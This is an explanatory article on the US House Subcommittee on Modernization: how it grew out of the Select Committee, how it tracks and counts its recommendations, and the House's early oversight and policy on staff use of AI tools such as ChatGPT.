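# The House Subcommittee on Modernization and the use of AI inside Congress

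## From select committee to subcommittee, 2019 to 2023

The Subcommittee on Modernization is a four-member panel of the US House of Representatives that works on the chamber's software, support offices and paperwork, and on the agencies that serve it. It belongs to the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the chamber's internal operations. That committee set up the panel in February 2023 to carry out 202 recommendations left by the temporary Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, has chaired it from the start. The subcommittee has since become one of the bodies steering how members of Congress and their staff use artificial intelligence in their own work, a subject the Select Committee had barely touched.

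### The Select Committee

The House created the Select Committee on January 4, 2019, the second day of the 116th Congress, through Title II of H.Res. 6, the resolution that set House rules for the new two-year term. Members voted on Title II separately and passed it 418 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2020). The floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2019), was friendly. Tom Cole, who managed the Republicans' debate time, called the proposal an excellent idea and regretted mainly that it left out the Senate. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, told colleagues that the House was "a fixer-upper" and went on to chair the committee.

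The select committee had six Democrats and six Republicans, unlike ordinary House committees, which mirror the party balance of the chamber. Seats were reserved for two first-term members, two members of the Rules Committee and two from House Administration. A recommendation needed the support of two-thirds of the members, or at least eight of the twelve, so neither party could pass one alone. The committee's brief covered seven areas, including House procedures and the calendar, staff pay and recruitment, administrative efficiency, and technology.

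The select committee had limited powers, however. The House gave it no legislative jurisdiction, so no bills came to it, and it could not issue subpoenas. It could study problems and recommend fixes, but others had to act on them. In one workaround, all twelve members sponsored H.Res. 756, which packaged 24 of their recommendations. Kilmer and Graves, a Georgia Republican who was the first vice chair, explained in *Introduction from Chair Derek Kilmer and Vice Chair Tom Graves* that the resolution went to the floor under the House Administration Committee's jurisdiction. The House agreed to it in March 2020 by 395 to 13, but it mostly told House offices to do things or study them, so someone still had to follow up.

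The House planned for the committee to last about a year, then extended it to the end of 2020 and again for another full Congress. The committee passed 97 recommendations in its first term and 105 in its second. The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022) attributes much of this success to how the members worked together. House committees usually give about two-thirds of their money and staff positions to the majority and one-third to the minority, but this one had a single budget and staff, and the chair and vice chair both approved each hire. Members held bipartisan planning retreats and alternated seats by party. From June 2021 they met witnesses around a table, with up to 30 minutes of open discussion per witness before any member took the usual five-minute turn.

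It is hard to tell how much the seating and the retreats mattered. The members were judging their own methods, and the two-thirds rule would have forced them to bargain across party lines anyway.

### Reform every few decades

Congress had a history of temporary reform committees going back to the 1940s, with mixed results, according to a 2020 account by the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The joint committee of 1945 and 1946 secured a major reorganization act within its two years. The next joint committee met in 1965, and Congress did not enact a version of its proposals until 1970. A joint committee that worked through the first half of 1993 held 36 hearings and heard 243 witnesses, but its bill failed.

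Some of the 1993 ideas survived anyway. When Republicans took control of the House in 1995, their new leaders picked out the proposals they liked, including one for a Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) to run the chamber's business operations. That officer now runs the House's technology. A House commission had proposed a similar post in the 1970s, but the House did not create one until party control changed almost twenty years later.

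No earlier reform committee had left behind a body to carry out its remaining recommendations. Bice made this point in her foreword to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024), the subcommittee's report on its first term. A partial precedent is the House Administration Committee's bipartisan Subcommittee on Administrative Oversight, which operated from 1991 to 1994 and much of whose work the CAO later took over. But that panel predated the 1993 proposals and had no list of reforms to carry out.

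By September 2022, members of the Select Committee were discussing what should follow it when it expired in January. One witness at their last hearing suggested renewing the committee, but Roll Call reported that lawmakers preferred a subcommittee within the House Administration Committee, which Rodney Davis, its senior Republican, called "the most logical place."

The Select Committee included the idea in its final proposals that November. In Recommendation 201, it called for a home for modernization within the House Administration Committee, on the grounds that this committee already had the jurisdiction to carry out the recommendations and adjust them over time. In Recommendation 202, it called for a new select committee at least every fourth Congress, or every eight years, to take up broader questions. Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, cast the only vote against. She explained in Roll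 Call's *‘Fix Congress’ committee says farewell, but not for long, members hope* (2022) that she supported the subcommittee but thought adding a recurring select committee was overkill.

### Resolution 118-01

By then Republicans had won the House, and it was not obvious they would adopt a project begun under a Democratic majority and chaired by a Democrat. William Timmons, the South Carolina Republican who had succeeded Graves as vice chair, said in November that aides to the incoming Republican leaders supported the subcommittee. The House Administration Committee created it on February 2, 2023, at the committee's first meeting of the new Congress. It did so through Committee Resolution 118-01, its own rules for the 118th Congress, so the full House did not have to vote. "To their credit, that's what the majority is doing," Kilmer said in Roll Call's *It's back*.

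The resolution makes the subcommittee responsible for modernizing the House and the rest of the legislative branch, for checking that offices carry out modernization projects, and for anything else the full committee refers to it. It also sets the membership at two from the majority and two from the minority. The new chairman of the Committee on House Administration, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, named four Republicans each to the subcommittees on elections and oversight, and two to Modernization, according to the committee's *House Administration Committee Adopts Rules and Announces Subcommittees for 118th Congress* (2023). In remarks released by the committee, Steil told the subcommittee's first hearing that it was "intentionally a 2-2 Committee" and that this was unusual in the House.

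The two Republicans were Bice and Mike Carey of Ohio. Bice became interested after her own orientation as a new member, which disappointed her enough that she sent Kevin McCarthy, by 2023 the Speaker, a list of changes. The Democrats were Joe Morelle of New York, who was also the senior Democrat on the full committee, and Kilmer, who had just joined House Administration. Kilmer had chaired the select committee and became the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He was therefore still involved when work began on carrying out the recommendations he had spent four years assembling.

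### What changed and what carried over

| | Select Committee, 2019 to 2023 | Subcommittee, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 members | 4 members |
| Party numbers | Six and six | Two and two |
| Standing | Temporary; the House extended it twice | Part of a standing committee, under rules that last one Congress |
| Bills | None came to it | Can amend bills and send them to the full committee |
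| Scope | Seven areas, including House rules and the calendar | Modernization of the House and legislative branch, within House Administration's jurisdiction |
| Seating | Alternating by party; roundtable from June 2021 | Roundtable, with the parties mixed |
| Planning | Bipartisan retreats | Bipartisan planning sessions |

The subcommittee's clearest gain is its power over bills, which the Select Committee lacked. In April 2024 it held a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, for two measures. One would replace hardbound copies of an annotated Constitution with digital ones, and the other dealt with the Congressional Research Service's access to data. Both later passed the full committee and the House. The bills were small, but this was the House Administration Committee's first subcommittee markup in 31 years.

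Equal party numbers matter less on the subcommittee than they did on the select committee. The subcommittee has two members from each party, so either side can block a measure with a tied vote. But the full committee, which had eight Republicans and four Democrats in the 118th Congress, can rewrite or ignore whatever the subcommittee sends up. There, the minority depends on the goodwill of the majority, which Steil, at least, seems to have offered.

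The House also gave up eight seats, along with the places reserved for first-term members and for the Rules Committee. This narrowed the reach of the work, because many of the Select Committee's recommendations concerned matters that House Administration does not control. In 2026 the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization & Innovation*, the subcommittee's current web page, still listed 18 open recommendations that only other committees or House leaders could act on. The subcommittee may also have lost the shared staff. Its list of the practices it kept includes the planning sessions, the roundtable, the mixed seating and regular consultation with support offices and outside experts, but does not mention a shared staff and budget.

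The subcommittee's "permanent home" has to be renewed every two years, because the House and each of its committees adopt new rules in each Congress. Resolution 118-01 governed the Committee on House Administration for two years, until the committee's *Committee Rules* for the 119th Congress, numbered 119-1, replaced it. The Republicans kept the subcommittee, and in 2025 they widened its remit and renamed it Modernization and Innovation. A future majority could end it by leaving it out of the next set of rules. The subcommittee needs only a vote of its parent committee to continue, whereas the Select Committee needed a vote of the whole House, so the subcommittee is easier both to renew and to drop.

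### The offices that do the work

Other offices have to carry out most of what the subcommittee wants done. The two officers who matter most here, the CAO and the Clerk, are elected by the House. The House Administration Committee, the Appropriations Committee and the Speaker's office are among those with a say over policy, oversight or funding for these officers and the other support offices (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The subcommittee can press these offices, question them in public and help them find money, but it is only one of several bodies they answer to.

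The CAO's staff run the House's technology, cybersecurity, purchasing and payroll. They include the House Digital Service, which builds software for House offices and began as a Select Committee recommendation. Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO, was the only witness at the subcommittee's first hearing, in March 2023.

A member who wants a bill usually goes to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys write the text so that it fits into existing law. The member then introduces the bill, on paper or electronically, and the Clerk's staff process it. The Clerk's staff also keep the House Journal and run the electronic voting system. Next, the Government Publishing Office checks the introduced bill against the Legislative Counsel's digital text and publishes it. If a member's aide has edited the draft without telling the attorneys, somebody has to reconcile the two versions, which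 delays publication. Because of this overlap, changing one office's software tends to require negotiation among all three.

The Library of Congress houses the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts answer questions and write reports for members and committees of both chambers. The House can change how its own offices work through a House resolution or an internal policy, but it needs the Senate and the president to change what the law requires of the Library. The subcommittee's new legislative authority was useful here, since both bills it marked up in 2024 concerned the Library.

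### AI in the House and laws about AI

The same division applies to artificial intelligence. The House can set rules for its own offices without the Senate or the president. It can decide which chatbots aides may use to summarize bills or draft replies to constituents, what information they may enter, and who checks the results. Rules on what AI companies may build or sell require legislation, which other committees handle. The subcommittee's jurisdiction covers the House and the legislative branch, but not the AI industry or the use of AI by executive branch agencies.

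The Select Committee left its successor very little on AI to work from. At a July 2022 hearing on unconventional ideas for fixing Congress, one witness, Joe Mariani, described how governments might use AI to predict problems and to test policies before adopting them. The committee gave this one short paragraph in its final report, in a passage that also covered four-year House terms and adding 150 seats to the chamber, all offered as ideas for "future reformers" to consider. The report is dated December 15, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subcommittee says on its current web page that AI was "barely on the House's radar" in the Select Committee's years.

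## Carrying out the recommendations, 2023 to 2026

The subcommittee inherited a list that included everyday matters such as flags, calendars and payroll. The Select Committee had closed 43 of its 202 recommendations before it expired. The subcommittee's four members met early in 2023 to rank the rest, and they left room to add their own projects.

### From recommendation to working tool

Once a recommendation had priority, the subcommittee talked to the office that would carry it out. For new software, this was often the House Digital Service, which since 2024 has been able to bring in contractors from nine companies it vetted in advance. A small group of offices from both parties tried an early version, and the developers revised it before offering it to the whole House. Many projects also needed money, which often came from the House's Modernization Initiatives Account.

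FlagTrack went through all of this within one Congress. Constituents can request a flag through their member's office, but several other entities handle the request before it is filled, which made the process slow and hard to follow. The House Digital Service used money from the account to build FlagTrack, which tracks each request. A test group of staff tried it first, and the whole House got it in September 2024. The Committee on House Administration called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive" in its December 2024 report on the subcommittee, but gave no figures for how many offices used the tool or how much time it saved.

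CaseCompass has taken longer. It covers casework, the help a member's office gives constituents in dealing with federal agencies. Each office keeps its own records, and the House has no standard way of labeling them. A dozen offices might each have a few constituents waiting on the same agency without any office noticing a wider backlog. With CaseCompass, an office removes identifying details from its cases, tags them by type and uploads them to a shared portal, which combines them with data from other offices. Members could then use the totals to decide which agencies to question or which laws to fix.

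A small bipartisan group of offices began testing CaseCompass in May 2024. Two years later it was still in development, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*, a status table from mid-2026. Some of the delay may be because CaseCompass, unlike FlagTrack, needs many offices to contribute cases and tag them in similar ways before its totals mean much. The idea has attracted some interest in the Senate, whose report on the 2026 funding law asked the chamber's Sergeant at Arms for advice on supporting casework, including by tracking combined data, according to Nextgov's *Government spending package includes money for House modernization efforts* (2025).

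When a committee clerk enters a draft hearing in the scheduling tool Deconflict, it shows which other committees are meeting at that time and which members would have to be in two places. Some clerks have moved hearings as a result. But committees don't have to enter their schedules, so the tool misses some conflicts. The House Digital Service reused Deconflict's scheduling features in HouseCal, a calendar of votes, hearings and meetings that it released to all House staff in July 2024.

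Bill drafting took more negotiation among the three offices that share the work. The Select Committee had wanted better tools for drafting bills together, but the Clerk and the Legislative Counsel asked for a study of the whole process first, and the subcommittee agreed. Meanwhile, the offices made some smaller changes. Since February 2024, the Legislative Counsel has sent staff each draft as a Word file, in which they can track their edits, and as a PDF, which they can no longer edit. This should make introduced bills less likely to differ from the attorneys' copy. A later pilot lets members skip the Government Publishing Office's proofreading if they want their bill online sooner.

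Some ideas failed at the research stage. The Select Committee had also asked for a tool to coordinate constituents' tour requests, and the House Digital Service looked into building one. It found that its tool would mostly copy TourTracker, a commercial product that more than 100 member offices already use. A much better tool would have needed direct access to other federal bodies' reservation systems, and several of those bodies refused. The subcommittee then asked TourTracker for a price to cover the whole House, decided it was too high, and closed the recommendation. The CAO saw too little demand to justify a House-wide contract, although it had not surveyed member offices.

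### Hearings, roundtables and two bills

The subcommittee held five hearings, three closed-door roundtables and one markup in the 118th Congress. After the opening hearing with the CAO, it held hearings on the Congressional Research Service in April 2023 and on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that September. A hearing in March 2024 covered legislative proposals, and the last, in September 2024, covered how the House would keep working after a catastrophe. None was mainly about AI, which the House Administration Committee was following through a separate series of short public reports.

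The first roundtable, in September 2023, brought together the three offices that handle bill text and led to the drafting changes. The other two, in May and June 2024, dealt with how companies sell to the House. At one, vendors described the obstacles they faced, and the CAO and her procurement staff attended the other. Progress since then has been slow. By mid-2026 the CAO had rewritten the web page that explains the approval process, and a House Administration working group was reviewing the purchasing guidelines.

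The two bills from the April 2024 markup, H.R. 7592 and H.R. 7593, both concerned the Congressional Research Service.

H.R. 7592 would end the printing of the Constitution Annotated, a reference work on how the Supreme Court has interpreted each part of the Constitution. Current law requires a hardbound edition every ten years and a supplement every two. The bill would replace both with digital versions on a public website, where the Library of Congress has offered the text since 2019. Bice told the House that congressional requests for printed copies had fallen from just over 1,000 in 2012 to 659 in 2022, while the website had received more than 28 million visits. In the same debate, Steil put the saving at $5 million (*Repeal Requirement for Congressional Research Service to Prepare Annotated Constitution and Supplements*, Congressional Record, 2024).

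H.R. 7593, the *Modernizing the Congressional Research Service's Access to Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have made a larger change. It would have let the Service's director obtain records and data directly from executive agencies and required the agencies to supply them "in a timely manner." The Service would have had to keep the material as confidential as the agency did, and its staff would have faced the same penalties for leaks. The Data Foundation (2024), whose president had testified at the subcommittee's March hearing, opposed the House-passed version and objected to the expanded access.

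The House passed both bills by voice vote on September 9, 2024, and the Senate referred them to its Rules Committee the next day, but neither went further before the Congress ended. LegiScan's *Modernizing the Congressional Research Service’s Access to Data Act* lists H.R. 7593 as dead. Bice reintroduced the Constitution Annotated bill in February 2025 as H.R. 1234. The House passed it again, but as of June 2026 it was still in the Senate Rules Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *H.R. 1234* (2025). The subcommittee's power to write bills has therefore produced no law so far, and the changes that took effect were mostly ones the House could make by itself.

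### The Modernization Initiatives Account

Congress created the account in the spending law for fiscal year 2021. The account received $2 million that year and the next, $10 million a year from 2023 to 2025, and $4 million for 2026. The House bill for 2027 would keep funding at that level, $6 million below the request, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

The account can pay for anything the Select Committee recommended or the House Administration Committee approves, provided the Appropriations Committee agrees first. The law set no procedure for vetting projects, and until 2023 the three committees decided on them informally. The subcommittee now works with the support offices on proposals and recommends projects to the Appropriations Committee's Legislative Branch Subcommittee. It has also started asking for a detailed description, a timeline and an estimate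 of later costs. The estimate is useful because the House has to keep paying to run a tool after the account has paid to build it.

Outsiders still can't easily see what the money has bought. In March 2026, BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, asked appropriators to restore the $10 million and require a comprehensive report on the account's projects.

On May 18, 2026, the appropriators approved a project outside AI, a navigation app for visitors to the Capitol combined with digital displays of the day's hearings and events. The CAO developed the proposal after consulting the Sergeant at Arms and the Capitol Police about security. The account has also funded a system for handling nominations to the military service academies and a project to give offices more choice of constituent communication software. Both were in development in mid-2026.

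### Counting closed recommendations

The subcommittee measures its progress by the number of recommendations it has closed, meaning those it has stopped pursuing. In December 2024 the total was 113, the Select Committee's 43 plus 70 more. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Recommendations and New Initiatives*, a later but undated document, puts the total at 136. Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's count was 152 by August 2026, with 71 fully implemented.

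These totals seem to count the same things. All of them leave out recommendations that the subcommittee closed without implementing, of which there were 10 in December 2024 and 14 when the total stood at 136. The committee states this for the first two totals, and the third appears to follow the same rule. The mid-2026 table has 21 closures that the earlier document lacks. Five of these are "not implemented," and adding the other 16 to 136 gives exactly 152.

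The last two totals, 136 and 152, are probably one too high, however, because the tables behind them list recommendation 21 twice. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) lists it once and gives a total of 132. Its table shows 22 closures, three of them not implemented, and the other 19 bring the earlier total of 113 to 132. The undated document adds only three more that count toward the total, which should make 135. Counting recommendation 21 twice would explain the 136, and the same error would carry through to 152.

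Adding up the tables, with each recommendation counted once, gives these figures:

| How the recommendation closed | By December 2024 | 2025 to mid-2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 67 | 4 | 71 |
| Partly implemented | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| In progress with a partner office | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Resolved | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Closed, as the subcommittee counts it | 113 | 38 | 151 |
| Not implemented | 10 | 9 | 19 |

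The second column includes recommendations 50 and 163, which are in the December 2025 table but missing from the other two.

Only four of the 38 recommendations closed since the start of 2025 were fully implemented, compared with 67 of the first 113, presumably because the easier ones went first. These add up to 151 closures, one fewer than the total of 152, but the difference hardly matters. In all, the House has fully implemented 71 of the 202 recommendations, or about 35 percent, so counting closures makes its progress look much greater than counting full implementations does.

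The definitions are also broad. "Resolved" means that another action or new information has dealt with the problem behind a recommendation. The subcommittee added two categories that the Select Committee had not used. "Partially implemented" covers recommendations whose remaining parts are unlikely to happen or no longer needed. "In progress with partner office" requires only that the responsible office has begun work. The subcommittee put the Capitol navigation and digital display recommendations in this category in 2026, when the project was funded but work was only beginning. It did the same with a recommendation for better casework technology, partly because of CaseCompass.

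Closing a recommendation before an app is finished may be reasonable, since a four-member panel has to stop following a project at some point and the CAO can finish the app without it. But the public count won't show whether the app ever works.

### Reasons for closing

Recommendation 8 was to look at paying House staff twice a month instead of monthly. The CAO reviewed the idea in 2020 and commissioned a fuller study in 2024. The study put the cost at $2 million to $4.8 million, on top of replacing the payroll system. The House would also have had to start paying staff in arrears and find a way to ease the hardship of the switch. The subcommittee judged the change too expensive and complex for now and closed the recommendation as not implemented, but noted that a future Congress could return to it.

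The subcommittee also labeled recommendation 112 "not implemented." It asked the House to study whether to allow remote internships permanently. The subcommittee considered the idea and kept the existing policy, under which interns may telework only in emergencies. It reasoned that interns need direct supervision and should not have remote access to the House network, and that people who can't move to Washington can apply to their own member's district office. The subcommittee defines "not implemented" as meaning that technical or logistical barriers make further action impossible or highly unlikely, but here it had mostly made a policy choice. It had also arguably done what the recommendation asked by studying the question.

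Recommendation 21 would have required House Information Resources, the CAO's technology department, to let member offices test new technologies. The House Digital Service now has an advisory group of offices that try out products it has built or approved, so the subcommittee called the recommendation partly implemented. But the House Administration Committee's oversight staff objected to offices testing software independently because of the cybersecurity risk, and wanted the technology department to keep its power to block unsafe products. The security concern is reasonable, but offices did not get the independence the recommendation was meant to give them.

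For recommendation 187, on software developed by outside civic technology groups, the subcommittee's staff consulted the House Ethics Committee and split the proposal into parts. The Ethics Committee did not object to House offices using open-source software, because its code is available for anyone to inspect and reuse. The CAO's cybersecurity staff had major concerns about offices using such software unless they could review it first. The Ethics Committee strongly disapproved of letting outside groups use House data and systems to build tools for the House, because a group could develop a product for free inside the House and then sell it. The committee did not foresee making an exception. Nobody objected to publishing more House data, which was already happening. The subcommittee also closed this recommendation as partly implemented.

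### What is still open

If the tables are right, 32 recommendations were still open in mid-2026. Of these, 18 are up to other committees or House leaders, though the Committee on House Administration does not name those 18. That would leave about 14 that the subcommittee could act on itself.

The subcommittee has closed at least one recommendation that depends on others to act. Recommendation 195, which it closed as not implemented, would let two members of different parties share the role of a bill's first sponsor. The House could allow this by changing its rules, and the offices that process bills could handle it after updating their systems. Emanuel Cleaver, a Missouri Democrat, has introduced a resolution to make the change, which is before the Rules Committee. The idea needs the support of that committee and the leadership.

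## First oversight and rules for AI in the House, 2023 to 2024

In mid-2023, almost no information about how Congress used AI was public. The Committee on House Administration said in December 2024 that it had found very little when it checked early in the 118th Congress. A few pilots and staff working groups existed, but some offices worried that the committees overseeing them would disapprove of experiments, and many hesitated because they were unsure which rules to follow.

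The committee borrowed a specialist from the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, according to *House ‘flash report’ on AI signals capacity gains*, a September 2023 FedScoop commentary. Marci Harris and Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing Congress, wrote the commentary. Wilson had recently been a senior aide on the committee, which may explain its warm tone.

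### Making offices report

The committee started with the four bodies closest to the legislative work: the Chief Administrative Officer, the Clerk, the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office. From August 2023 it asked them for monthly written updates. It also asked each to keep an AI use-case inventory, a list of the tasks for which it used AI, and publish it on a public website. A 2020 executive order had already required executive agencies to catalogue their AI uses, but it did not bind Congress. The committee also wanted governance documents that followed the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and updates on any pilots, advisory committees or staff training.

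The NIST framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. An organization decides who is responsible and under what rules ("govern"), works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong ("map"), tests for those problems ("measure"), and deals with them ("manage"). The committee chose it because it expected the framework to become a standard. But the framework doesn't specify which uses a legislature should allow, so each body still had to write its own policy.

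The committee summarized the answers in eight short public flash reports, partly "to force internal discussion." The leaders of both parties on the full committee and the subcommittee directed all of them. The subcommittee released four monthly reports in 2023, and the full committee released the other four in 2024.

The Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023), the first in the series, came out on September 14 and mostly described plans. The Library had five AI uses in development, and the Government Publishing Office had three pilots waiting for its governance documents. The House was also considering less conventional ideas, such as a tool that would let people question historical members of Congress through their archives.

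By the second report, on October 20, the Library, the Publishing Office and the Clerk all had public inventories. The CAO had a list of more than 200 possible AI uses but had not published it. In the third report, on November 14, the committee "strongly" encouraged the CAO to publish the list. It also told the CAO to finish reviewing cloud vendors before exploring other AI tools. By then, the Publishing Office had issued an AI directive covering all its units.

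The fourth report, on December 18, contained a compromise. The CAO would keep a full inventory for House staff, and the committee would publish selected parts of it, so the public pressure on the CAO worked only in part. The first selection had nine entries. They included drafting replies to constituents, correcting the grammar of draft bills, and checking by zip code that a constituent lived in the member's district. Another was the Clerk's Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law.

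In 2024 the committee moved to quarterly updates and added the Smithsonian Institution, the Capitol Police and the Architect of the Capitol, which maintains the buildings. The uses became much more varied. Smithsonian researchers identified birds from recordings of their calls, while the police used commercial software to look for threats to members and staff. The Architect and the police also kept their inventories internal, so three of the seven were not public. The committee nonetheless wrote in its final report that it had "required public disclosure of AI use cases."

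### The ChatGPT trial

Much of what the House knew about its staff's use of AI came from a trial of one chatbot. John Clocker, the deputy CAO, described the trial in testimony to the committee, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The CAO's lawyers and cybersecurity staff reviewed several products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Only ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, met House requirements, and only after the CAO secured changes to its terms and conditions. In June 2023 the committee approved it for research and evaluation, with non-sensitive data only.

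The House Digital Service gave free licenses to just over 200 staff from about 150 member, committee and leadership offices. In return, the staff had to report regularly on what worked and what failed. Clocker dates the start of this phase to April 2023, two months before the committee's approval. The House recorded more than 200 uses, which the CAO sorted into five groups: representation, legislation, constituent services, communications and operations.

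Staff found the chatbot useful for proofreading, summarizing reports, formatting data and drafting memos, letters and press releases. It was less reliable on legislative text and court cases, and it had trouble writing in a member's own style. Participants praised it for saving time, and one said it spared interns trivial work. But these were impressions, and people who join such a trial are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than their colleagues. The CAO published no measurements of time saved or errors made.

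A second phase began in January 2024 with the CAO, the Clerk and other support offices. The CAO wanted to try the tool on tasks such as spotting anomalies in the House's finances and writing job descriptions. By summer, the CAO had found that these offices had more specialized and often more technical uses for AI than members' offices did.

In February 2024 the CAO stopped paying for the licenses. Offices could still buy them and no longer had to report on their use. The CAO hoped that dropping the reporting requirement would encourage more people to use the tool, but the reports had probably been the House's best source of information about how people used it.

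### AI in software the House already used

While the trial was running, the committee looked at the companies that sold software to House offices and realized that AI was "already saturating operations within the House." Throughout 2023, vendors had been adding AI features to products staff used daily. An aide might find AI in a casework program after an update, without ever visiting a chatbot's website.

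This made a short list of approved chatbots much less useful for controlling AI. Clocker told the committee that the House had already approved about 160 cloud services, and that the CAO's cybersecurity staff would have to re-examine any that added AI. The committee therefore turned to purchasing, because a company selling to the House needs its approval and money, and the House can ask about AI before giving either.

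The fifth flash report announced this focus in April 2024, and the sixth described the committee's follow-up in July. Between April and June, the committee added questions about AI to the House's technology approval forms and began using them in funding decisions. It also started contacting every approved vendor of casework or transcription software. Over the summer, it met vendors to explain the House's expectations and ask what AI features they planned to release soon.

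Reviewing purchases does not catch every use of AI, however. A vendor can add a feature between one approval and the next, and staff can open a free chatbot in a browser without buying anything. Scans of network traffic suggested that up to a quarter of House staff were regularly using generative AI, according to *Unleashing Efficiency*, a paper on AI in congressional offices. That would be far more people than were in the CAO's trial.

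### The hearing and the roundtable

The full committee held a public hearing on AI in the legislative branch on January 30, 2024. The witnesses were Clocker, Judith Conklin of the Library of Congress, Hugh Halpern of the Government Publishing Office and Taka Ariga of the Government Accountability Office, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Innovation Within the Legislative Branch*. Steil and Morelle both mentioned a recent robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024). The witnesses mostly described early successes, such as using AI to make old copyright records easier to search.

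Deputy CAO Clocker was more cautious, saying that AI should add to the work of congressional staff and not replace their judgment, and that the House's existing security tools might not be enough as attackers also adopted AI. Clocker wanted each member to decide how much their own office would use AI, and suggested a model policy that offices could adapt.

On March 19 the committee held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might hand over to AI. The outside experts were Elham Tabassi of NIST, John Turner of the Defense Department, Jennifer Pahlka of the Federation of American Scientists and Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology. The CAO, the Clerk, the Parliamentarian and four other House officials also took part, and about 150 chiefs of staff attended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026),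 a Washington Post investigation. The committee called it the first known time that elected officials had directly discussed using AI in parliamentary operations. That seems overstated, since its members had discussed much the same subject in public seven weeks earlier.

The committee published five guardrails in the April flash report, drawing on the roundtable and other documents:

- **Human oversight:** People make the final decisions, especially important ones.
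- **Clear policies:** Written rules cover privacy, data security and ethics, and offices keep accurate inventories.
- **Testing:** Offices check a tool for reliability and bias before they use it, and keep checking afterwards.
- **Transparency:** Offices are open about how they use AI and consider disclosing its part in drafting bills or other significant work.
- **Training:** Members and staff learn what the tools can and cannot do.

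The guardrails were general principles for offices to apply as they saw fit. The committee asked offices only to consider disclosing their use of AI, and the House's standards for official mail did not then require members to tell constituents when AI had produced something. The House Communications Standards Commission agreed that March to review those standards. The committee disclosed in a footnote that it had used an AI tool to help edit the guardrails.

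### The House AI policy

The House took longer to adopt binding rules. The committee had asked the CAO for an AI policy in August 2023. The CAO shared a preliminary draft in March 2024, consulted NIST in May and formally submitted the policy in late June. The committee approved it as House Information Technology Policy 8 in late August, and the committee and the CAO announced it on September 19. The CAO delayed widespread AI training until the policy was in place, although the committee had asked it in April not to wait.

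The House has not released the text of its AI policy because it contains sensitive cybersecurity recommendations, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). The public has only an overview and the accounts of people who have read the policy. The POPVOX Foundation reviewed the House's internal guidelines, and The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* summarizes its findings. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that doesn't involve sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval for riskier tasks, such as drafting letters to constituents or a member's talking points. They may not put a constituent's personal information into an AI tool in casework.

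The rules therefore depend on the task as well as the tool. An aide could use a chatbot to summarize a public report without asking anyone, but would need permission to use it to answer a constituent's letter.

Any House employee can propose a new tool or use through an online form. The CAO's cybersecurity staff investigate it, and senior staff in the House AI Center, a unit the CAO set up in 2024, discuss the findings. The CAO then sends a recommendation to the House Administration Committee, which decides. The policy also calls for a full review of the rules at least once per annual session.

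The House can fast-track some uses of AI, including those that supplement assistive technology for people with disabilities. The best-known example predates the policy. In July 2024, Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat with a neurological condition that had weakened her voice, announced that she was using an AI model of her voice as it had been before the illness. A reviewer would have had little to worry about, because Wexton chose her own words and had agreed to the imitation. An AI tool that transcribes meetings for a deaf aide might need more careful review, because it could pass confidential conversations to a vendor.

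By contrast, the committee says the policy prohibits staff from making deepfake images and using them without the owner's permission. The POPVOX Foundation does not mention permission in its account. If the committee's wording is exact, the policy might still allow deepfakes used with permission.

The ban applies only to House users, so the House policy could not have stopped two uses of AI in 2024. Early that year, many congressional offices received phone calls in AI-generated voices of people killed by guns, as part of a campaign against gun violence. In October, candidates running against Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, agreed to debate an unauthorized bot based on his public statements.

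The seventh flash report, in October 2024, mainly covered the new policy. It also included the CAO's assessment that its chatbot trial was a success and a model for testing other new technologies.

### What the status tables measure

The eighth and last flash report, on December 20, 2024, has two status tables, one for July 2023 and one for that month. The House Administration Committee assessed each body in five areas. In July 2023 it entered "NI," for "Needed Information," in 13 of the 20 places for the original four bodies:

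| Area | Bodies marked "Needed Information" in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Executive-level governance assessment | CAO, Clerk, Publishing Office, Library |
| Staff working groups | Publishing Office, Library |
| Finding and openly reporting AI uses | None |
| Pilots or experiments | CAO, Clerk, Publishing Office, Library |
| Innovation labs | Clerk, Publishing Office, Library |

The July table has only dashes for the Smithsonian, the Architect and the Capitol Police because the committee had not yet included them. By December 2024, no dashes or "NI" marks remained, and the committee concluded that all seven bodies had made progress.

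Some of that change was in what the committee knew. In July 2023, the committee marked the CAO as "NI" for pilots, even though it had approved ChatGPT Plus for the CAO's trial a month earlier. The Library received the same mark, but it had been using machine learning to read scanned documents for more than a decade. The July table probably reflects what the committee could find in public sources, so it understates the AI work already under way.

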